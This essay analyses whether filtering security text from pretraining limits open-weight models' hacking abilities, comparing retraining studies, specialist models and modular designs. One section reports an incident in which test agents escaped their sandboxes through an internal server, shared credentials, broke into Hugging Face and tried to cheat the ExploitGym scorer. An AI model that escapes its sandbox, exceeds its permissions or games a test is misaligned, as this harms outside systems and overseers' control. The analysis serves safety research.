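Cisco trained Foundation-Sec-8B on about 5.1 billion tokens, 17 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. RedSage's training data included 11.7 billion tokens of web text, 38 times as many as the attack used. If a little under a quarter of that was general educational text, the security text was still about 30 times as large as the attack's dataset. MiST's developers wanted to show how little text is enough, but they still used more than three times as much as the attack did.

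A common rule of thumb converts these figures into computation:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For Foundation-Sec-8B, this gives 6 × 8 billion × 5.1 billion, or about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations. To convert operations into time, the table below uses the 558 trillion operations per second that O'Brien and colleagues measured on each H100 processor during pretraining. That speed is optimistic, since their own retraining took 34 GPU-hours and this calculation gives six. The table therefore also gives the time at the slower pace of that retraining, treating the H100 and H200 as equally fast. The prices assume an illustrative rate of $3 per GPU-hour.

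| Training run | Tokens | Operations | GPU-hours, fast estimate | GPU-hours, slow estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* retraining | 305 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 6 | 34 | $20 to $100 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 5.1 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 120 | 660 | $370 to $2,000 |
| RedSage, web text only | 11.7 billion | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 280 | 1,500 | $840 to $4,600 |

RedSage's developers needed about 3,200 GPU-hours for the web text, on older A100 processors. At $3 an hour, that would be $9,600. These figures exclude collecting the text, failed runs and salaries, which could easily cost more than the computing. Still, a small company or a determined individual could afford retraining on this scale.

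Pretraining a model costs far more than training it further on security text. Meta trained Llama 3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained RedSage's base model on 36 trillion. In both cases, the security text added about one token for every 3,000 in the original training. Someone who specializes an open-weight model doesn't have to pay for that original training.

As a share of pretraining, though, the *Deep Ignorance* attack used more data than Cisco or RedSage added. Its 305 million tokens were about one for every 1,800 that the model had already been trained on. If resistance grows in proportion to pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues have already tested a larger relative amount than the specialized models use.

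Evidence from smaller models suggests that the amount of data needed to undo filtering doesn't grow in proportion to pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical text from the training data of models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, and trained each on about 20 tokens per parameter. The largest was therefore trained on about nine times as many tokens as the smallest. Yet to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, the smallest filtered model needed 130,000 tokens of such papers and the largest needed 100,000. Rathi and Radford also found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their pretraining to catch up. The number of added tokens is therefore probably a better guide than their share of pretraining, but nobody has tested a filtered model against as many as Cisco or RedSage used. Filtering could remain effective through billions of added tokens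 or fail soon after 305 million.

### Why other experiments found less resistance

Much of the gap between 100,000 tokens and 305 million probably comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict the text of medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did. A model can get better at this by learning the papers' style, such as their stock phrases and section headings, without learning much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, which are harder to answer from style alone. The models also differed in size and subject, so the two figures don't necessarily contradict each other.

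Rathi and Radford used the same kind of measure and found that deleting whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, had only a small advantage over RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took 1.5 times as much retraining after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as much after deleting individual medical tokens. Before any retraining, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For the document-filtered model, the figure was about one-thirtieth.

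Filtering can also be combined with active suppression. After every 50 steps of pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the deleted medical documents. Their largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens of retraining to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, from threefold in the smallest model. General ability fell only slightly, though the model did get somewhat worse at biology. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is tiny compared with any of the security collections.

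### An experiment that removed security papers

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) did filter out some security text. They built a training set from 16 billion tokens of web pages, program code and general research papers, then added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: security, virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The security text consisted of research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. They trained some models on everything and others with particular subjects left out.

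To see whether the knowledge was easy to restore, they retrained the filtered models on about half a million tokens from each missing subject, repeating the sample up to 200 times. They tested models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As model size increased, the filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones on the missing subjects and became harder to retrain, but they stayed close on everything else. These results are encouraging for filtering, although the team ran each of the two largest sizes only once.

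But it is weak evidence about attacks. Academic papers on cryptography and networking are very different from hacking tutorials, and the researchers did not remove security pages from the web text or exploits from the program code. They measured how well the models predicted papers, averaging the main results over several subjects, and did not ask any model to find or exploit a flaw. Their retraining used only about one three-hundredth as much distinct text per subject as the *Deep Ignorance* attack. They expect even filtered models to recover partially with much longer retraining.

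The team also tested imperfect filtering by hiding the subject labels on half the training data, so that the filter let those documents through. The filtered models then predicted text on the subjects meant to be removed as well as the unfiltered model had after 85 percent of its training. Models trained with the team's own method, which steers each subject into a removable part of the model, only matched the unfiltered model at 60 percent of its training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a related method that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia.

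A miss rate of half is extreme. RedSage's classifier missed only about a tenth of security articles, and a developer could miss fewer by discarding anything even slightly suspicious. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can make a good filter this way, given enough pretraining. In security, though, this would also delete much of the text that defenders need.

### Why security may be harder to filter

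O'Brien and colleagues tested their idea that filtering works on precise knowledge but not on general tendencies. To test the part about tendencies, they compared two 1.7-billion-parameter models from an earlier study, one trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content and one on unfiltered text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to retraining, and it was easier to mislead with a few examples of bad behaviour in the prompt.

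Attack ability doesn't fit neatly into either category. Facts about a particular flaw are precise, so a filter might remove them. Willingness to attack a stranger's server is a tendency. But much of an intruder's work is ordinary programming that a security filter would leave in, such as reading unfamiliar code, noticing a missing check and fixing a failed script. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) notes that even WMDP-Cyber, the security counterpart of WMDP-Bio, mixes dangerous material with harmless computing knowledge. Roland and colleagues warn that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no way to separate them cleanly.

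*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes the same point mathematically. It treats training as a channel that carries information from a safe dataset and a harmful one into the model's parameters. If a filter removes every harmful sample, the parameters contain no information about those samples. But training on the safe data may still have produced features that help with the harmful task, so complete filtering doesn't guarantee that the task will be hard to learn later. For exploitation, the safe data would include billions of lines of source code.

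Models can also learn from small fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Attack techniques are similarly scattered through bug reports, software tests and patch notes. A filter that evaluates whole documents must either keep the fragment or remove the entire page, including its useful content.

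Training a model through practice, as Cantina did with apex-flash-1, is another possible way around a filter. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this, because their attack gave the model papers to read instead. A model can't easily practise biology without a laboratory, but to practise security it needs only a computer running the vulnerable program.

Security references are also unusually compact and easy to supply. Ovadia and colleagues built part of MiST's seed text from public catalogues of weaknesses (CWE), attack patterns (CAPEC), attackers' techniques (ATT&CK) and countermeasures (D3FEND). A filtered model with a search tool could look things up in the same catalogues. It wouldn't learn to write a difficult exploit from them, but they would replace many of the descriptions the filter had removed.

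None of this shows that filtering would fail in security. A filtered model might lack the background to understand an exploit write-up, or might succeed at practice tasks too rarely to learn much from them. To find out, researchers would have to remove security text from a capable model's pretraining data, then try continued pretraining, practice tasks and a search tool on it, separately and together. Running the same tests on an unfiltered copy would show how much extra work the filter had caused.

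### Official advice and developers' disclosures

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable protections for open-weight models, because nobody can reactivate an ability that a model never learned. However, someone can still teach the model that ability. The framework also notes that filtered models can use dangerous information given to them, and that researchers don't yet know which training text produces which abilities. It recommends several layers of protection. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also lists the choice of training data as an unsolved problem.

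Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI laboratories already filter training data in a basic way for safety, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. O'Brien and colleagues found similar statements from these three companies and from Anthropic. They mention no developer that removes text on cyberattacks, but the companies' statements are too vague to rule this out.

This vagueness makes the specialized models harder to interpret. Rathi and Radford's examples include Meta's report on Llama 3, the family that includes Foundation-Sec-8B's base model, Llama 3.1-8B. If Meta removed any security text, it left enough for that model to score 63 percent on root-cause mapping before Cisco added any training data.

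## What filtering a general-purpose model achieves when specialists exist

The table compares one specialized model from each developer with the general-purpose model it came from.

| Specialized model | Base model | What the developer added | Result against the base | Refusals | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Fine-tuning for finding and fixing flaws, amount unpublished | 55 confirmed issues in V8, against 47 | Fewer in the later 3.8 version | Restricted |
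| Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1-8B | 5.1 billion tokens of security text from the web | 72.0% on root-cause mapping, against 63.0%; no gain on CyberMetric | Chat versions refuse most harmful requests, one of them largely because of its system prompt | Open weights |
| RedSage, before instruction tuning | Qwen3-8B-Base | About 12.5 billion tokens, mostly on security | 84.6% average on nine tests, against 80.8% | Not an aim of the training | Open weights |
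| WhiteRabbitNeo-V2-8B | Llama 3.1-8B | About 100,000 samples | No measurable difference on four knowledge tests | Accepts requests that other models refuse | Open weights |
| GPT-6 Cyber | GPT-6 Astra | Amount unpublished | 40.3% recall in web penetration testing, against 32% | Far fewer | Restricted |
| apex-flash-1 | GLM-5.3-Flash | Practice on 150 tasks | 40 of 60 tasks, against 36, which could be chance | Altered in a separate experimental variant | Open weights |

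On these tests, the base models scored at least about four-fifths as high as the specialists made from them. The added training helped more on some harder tasks, such as MiST's test on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions and, by one account, GPT-5.5-Cyber's exploit building. Lucky guesses also raise every model's score on a multiple-choice test, which makes the base models look closer to the specialists than they are. Still, the open specialists began with most of the ability the tests measure. Their base models were trained on a great deal of security material, and there is no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or Z.ai had filtered the subject out.

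These cases therefore show how easily a developer can add security data to an unfiltered model, but not how hard it would be to restore a filtered one. The nearest real example is Evo 2, a biology model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers left viral genomes out of its training data, and some of its hazardous abilities improved when researchers later fine-tuned it on the missing genomes. But as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so nobody can tell how much of the lost ability came back.

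### Why one unfiltered model may be enough

An attacker can choose any available model and needs only one that works. Filtering a general-purpose model makes no difference to an attacker who uses a different one. Kassianik and colleagues come close to this argument when they write that serious attackers can train their own models. Attackers' options are also growing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon be about as good as OpenAI's at finding and exploiting weaknesses.

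A small example with invented numbers shows when filtering helps. Suppose an attacker can download models A, B and C, which complete 60, 58 and 40 out of 100 exploit tasks. Specializing any of them adds 5 tasks, and filtering a model's pretraining data halves its original score. The attacker's best option is then:

V = max(a, b, c) + 5

Here a, b and c are the three models' scores before specialization. The table shows the scores after it:

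| Models filtered | A | B | C | Attacker's best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 63 | 45 | 65 |
| C | 65 | 63 | 25 | 65 |
| A | 35 | 63 | 45 | 63 |
| A and B | 35 | 34 | 45 | 45 |
| A, B and C | 35 | 34 | 25 | 35 |

Filtering C achieves nothing, because no attacker would have chosen it. Filtering A reduces the number of tasks the attacker can complete by only 2, because B is nearly as good. A developer who filters the leading model can at most remove its lead over the best unfiltered rival. If B had scored 40 instead of 58, filtering A alone would have cut the attacker's best option from 65 to 45.

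The last row depends on how much of the lost ability an attacker can restore. If retraining recovered two-thirds of what the filter had removed from A, the specialized model would complete 55 tasks (30 + 20 + 5). Filtering all three models would then reduce the number of tasks the attacker can complete by 10 instead of 30. Nobody has measured the recovered fraction for security.

A developer can't filter a model that people have already downloaded. If every developer started filtering tomorrow, the attacker in the example could keep using the old A, and the best option would stay at 65. Filtering could only slow the improvement that would otherwise come with newer models. Even that effect might not last long, since developers can also improve an old base model. Z.ai didn't pretrain a new base model for GLM-5.3, yet it scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 at building full exploits.

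The attacker's best option could also be a general-purpose model. Axios reports that Z.ai let one such model, GLM-5.3, practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once it released the weights. Filtering every new base model would require competing companies in several countries to agree. In August, the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-source models, but Z.ai is based in China.

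### Strong models, time and unskilled attackers

The example also suggests that filtering is worth most in a model well ahead of everything an attacker could download. Filtering may also work better in strong models. Rathi and Radford found that it became more effective as their models grew. Roland and colleagues found the same, and suggest that a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do without text on that subject. A larger model would get more of its improvement from the subject's own text, so it would lose more when a developer removes that text.

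The strongest models today are closed, so attackers can't retrain them and must get past their refusals and the checks around them. O'Brien and colleagues argue that filtering training data could still help, because checks on users' requests are unlikely to stop every attack. A developer could also make a better case that a model is safe if even people with full access to its weights failed to bring out the dangerous ability.

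However, strong models owe much of their security skill to general coding ability, as Opus 5 showed. The experiments that found filtering more effective in larger models did not test whether a large model could work out an exploit from its knowledge of ordinary code.

Filtering might also give defenders more time to fix their software. Open-weight models trail closed ones by several months on security tasks, but that delay exists because some developers keep their weights private, and filtering the closed models would not lengthen it. If the developer of the best open-weight model filtered its successor, attackers would have to wait only until another unfiltered model reached the same level. That wait would be very short for quick searches for flaws, where the leading open-weight models perform almost equally well. It might be longer for difficult exploits, where GLM-5.3 got further than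 the other open-weight models in Hacktron's test.

A developer also has to decide on a filter before pretraining, often long before anyone knows how dangerous the finished model will be. By the time Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for safety testing, filtering its training data would have required pretraining a new base model. Defenders may also be unable to use all of the extra time, because fixing flaws can take much longer than finding them, as OpenAI's search of Linux showed.

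Only one person has to collect security text and retrain a model before unskilled attackers can download it. This weakens another reply, that filtering hinders attackers who can't do that work themselves. If retraining costs $2,000 and 1,000 people download the result, that is $2 each, and none of them needs to understand the method. People already share WhiteRabbitNeo's early models and compressed copies of apex-flash-1 in this way.

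The reply is more convincing for people who don't run models themselves. Criminals who jailbreak commercial models use the best model they can easily reach, which may not be the best one that exists. If a commercial developer had filtered its model, a criminal who got past the refusals would get less useful answers. Some would move to another service, and some might give up. No one has measured how many would do either.

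### Attacks that nobody asked for

These arguments all concern people who choose a model for an attack. A general-purpose agent may also attack a system without being told to, while working on something else. Open specialists matter much less in that case, because nobody is choosing among models and the potential harm depends on what this particular agent can do. In the example, filtering A would cut the number of exploit tasks it could complete from 60 to 30, regardless of what B and C could do.

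The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an attack of this kind. OpenAI was testing what several models could do by running ExploitGym on them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol carried out most of what followed. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was not supposed to have internet access. The agents installed software packages through Artifactory, a server on OpenAI's own network.

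The behaviour had started during training. In May, an agent left a note on Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent used Artifactory, which could reach the internet to download packages, to send a request to an outside address. The agents' activity took the server down on July 4, and OpenAI rebuilt it. The managers handling the outage did not know that agents had been using the server as a message board. By July 8, agents had restored the message board and their internet access.

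On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them with the other agents. The next day, agents exploited two previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. One, in how its servers handled the HDF5 data format, let the agents extract more credentials. The other let them run commands on the servers. By July 12, they had administrator-level access in several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of connected servers). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face a day later.

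The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from those 198. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes a study by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. The study found that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, and that they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

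Some agents had read that ExploitGym also checks whether an exploit uses the intended flaw. OpenAI's version did not check this, so most of them already had the answer they needed, and the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

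A filter on attack data would probably not have prevented the first steps, because leaving a note on a shared server takes no knowledge of hacking. Making a server send requests on someone else's behalf is a well-known attack, and so is the method that let agents run commands at Hugging Face. A model that had never read about these attacks might not have noticed that it could use them. Nobody had published the two Hugging Face flaws, so no filter could have removed a description of them, but a model that knows the general type of flaw has a better idea of where to look.

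However, the agents had internet access by then and could have looked up much of what a filter had removed. The agents also shared what they learned, so only one had to discover each step. About 1,200 agents used the message board. Suppose each had an independent chance p of finding a particular step. The chance that at least one of them would find it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)¹²⁰⁰

If p is one in 1,000, P is about 70 percent. A filter that halved each agent's chance of success would lower P only to about 45 percent, and one that cut it to a tenth would lower P to about 11 percent. This calculation assumes the agents' chances were independent, which they were not, but it shows why a filter would need a large effect on each agent to stop a group.

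A filter would also not change the agents' reasons for attacking. OpenAI found that the agents increasingly tried to search for hidden files and test the limits of their tools during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. One agent called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning but still weighed this against finding a solution. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment, meaning the model's goals and conduct, as of security. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering does little to change tendencies like these.

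Filtering might therefore have limited how far the agents got, but better isolation and training that did not reward cheating would have addressed the causes more directly. OpenAI has since tightened its sandboxes, restricted internet access and used more computing power to monitor the agents' reasoning. A developer with a filtered model would need these measures too, because it would still have to run tests like ExploitGym to check whether the filter had worked. Isolation would also keep an agent from downloading an open specialist model to make up for what the filter had removed.

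### What defenders would lose

The same incident shows how filtering could hurt defenders. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in. If Z.ai had filtered attack data out of the model, it might have accepted Hugging Face's requests but failed to recognize the intruders' methods. Staff could have given the model reference material, but they would first have had to work out which material was relevant.

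*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) warns that removing dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and beneficial uses, can create blind spots in a model's safety mechanisms. For example, a model that doesn't recognize a piece of malware may fail to refuse a request to improve it. Rathi and Radford provide some evidence against this, since they could still train their filtered models to behave appropriately on medical questions, the subject they had removed. But a request to improve malware can be harder to recognize than a medical question, because it may look like ordinary programming.

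Barez, Fu and colleagues also doubt that a developer can remove an ability by removing facts, because a model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into a dangerous skill. Stephen Casper co-led the *Deep Ignorance* experiment and co-wrote their paper, so the same person can support filtering and have doubts about it.

Open specialist models reduce both the harm filtering does to defenders and the obstacle it poses to attackers. If a filtered general-purpose model lacks the security knowledge a defender needs, the defender can download an unfiltered specialist, just as an attacker can. If developers filtered every base model, the best models available to defenders and attackers would both get worse. Filtering alone can't favour defenders, so a developer who wants to do that has to give them something attackers can't get.

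### A filtered general model with a restricted specialist

A developer could offer the public a filtered general-purpose model and give approved defenders a specialist model that has the knowledge the public model lacks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discussed asking users to prove, for instance, that they were certified security experts. Such schemes were hypothetical then, but OpenAI and Google now check users in much this way. OpenAI's public model still has the knowledge and refuses some uses of it, whereas a filtered model would lack it.

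One way to build the pair is to pretrain a filtered base and then train a copy of it on security. Roland and colleagues tried this with 800-million-parameter models. They left their security papers out of the base's pretraining data, then trained a small add-on called an adapter on those papers mixed with general text. With the adapter, the model predicted security papers about as well as one pretrained on them. This suggests the specialist is easy to build, but an attacker with the public base and the same papers could train the same adapter.

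The result may not carry over to real models, because the comparison model was trained on only about 40 million tokens of security papers, so the adapter had little to learn to match it. A commercial model may have been trained on thousands of times as much security text. Igor Shilov and colleagues also note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that, according to some earlier studies, training on a subject after pretraining may work less well than including it in pretraining. If so, the pair would cost the developer more and be harder for an attacker to copy.

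A developer can avoid training two models by confining the knowledge to a removable part of one. Roland and colleagues call their version gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). A language model processes text in a series of layers. GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer, next to a larger core. The output of that part of a layer is:

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + mₙEₙ(h_in)

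In this formula, h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core and the other Es are the modules. Each m is 1 if its part is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. When the model trains on a security paper, the core and the security module both help predict the text. Training always adjusts the security module but adjusts the core only sometimes (half the time in the main experiment), so most of what is specific to security ends up in the module. Training on general text sometimes includes a randomly chosen module, so that the core works equally well with or without one.

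With the security module switched off, the model predicted the text of security papers about as badly as a model that had never been trained on them, and a little retraining did not restore the knowledge. With four modules, a developer can offer 16 combinations of subjects from one training run. Training five separately filtered models would have taken five times as much computing. Roland and colleagues suggest that a company could switch modules on for authorized users, or delete them before releasing the weights.

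Shilov and colleagues divide the model in a similar way but reserve some of its existing parts for the sensitive subject instead of adding modules. They removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model then needed 92 million tokens of retraining on biology to predict biology text as well as an ordinary model. A strictly filtered model needed the same amount, while a model whose biology knowledge they had tried to erase after training needed 13 million. Their method made training on general knowledge about 5 or 6 percent less efficient.

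Neither team tested whether a model could exploit a flaw. Roland and colleagues say they don't know how later instruction tuning or RL would affect the separation. This gap is serious because Z.ai's models improved so much at exploitation after pretraining. If a developer removed the security module and then trained the model on long programming tasks, the core might still learn to exploit software. Roland and colleagues also expect that using GRAM in a commercial model would take significant effort and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid.

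*Deep Ignorance* suggests a simpler arrangement in a footnote, in which a company connects a filtered private model to a reference library that only trusted users can reach. The company could update the library daily or cut off a user who misused it. However, much of the material in a security library would already be public, so an untrusted user could paste it into the prompt. The restriction would matter mainly for material that is hard to find elsewhere, such as reports of unfixed flaws.

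All these arrangements rely on the developer to decide who counts as a defender. Mayoral-Vilches gives another reason for defenders to run specialized models on their own machines instead of using remote services. Users of his company's software routinely paste working passwords and the names of live servers into their prompts. If most security work goes through a few AI companies, he warns, a single breach at one of them could expose a large share of the world's security secrets, or a government could misuse them. A developer could license its restricted specialist to approved organizations for private use, but a single leaked copy would give attackers the same model.

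Open specialists limit what these arrangements can do against deliberate misuse, but a developer can still use the arrangements to reduce the risk from its own agents. An agent that books travel or edits spreadsheets doesn't need a security module, so the company running it could switch the module on only for security work. Roland and colleagues cite the security principle of least privilege, under which each user or program gets only the permissions its task requires. They apply it to users' access to a model's abilities, but it fits agents just as well. It would have been harder to apply to the July agents, who would have needed the module because their assigned task was to exploit software.
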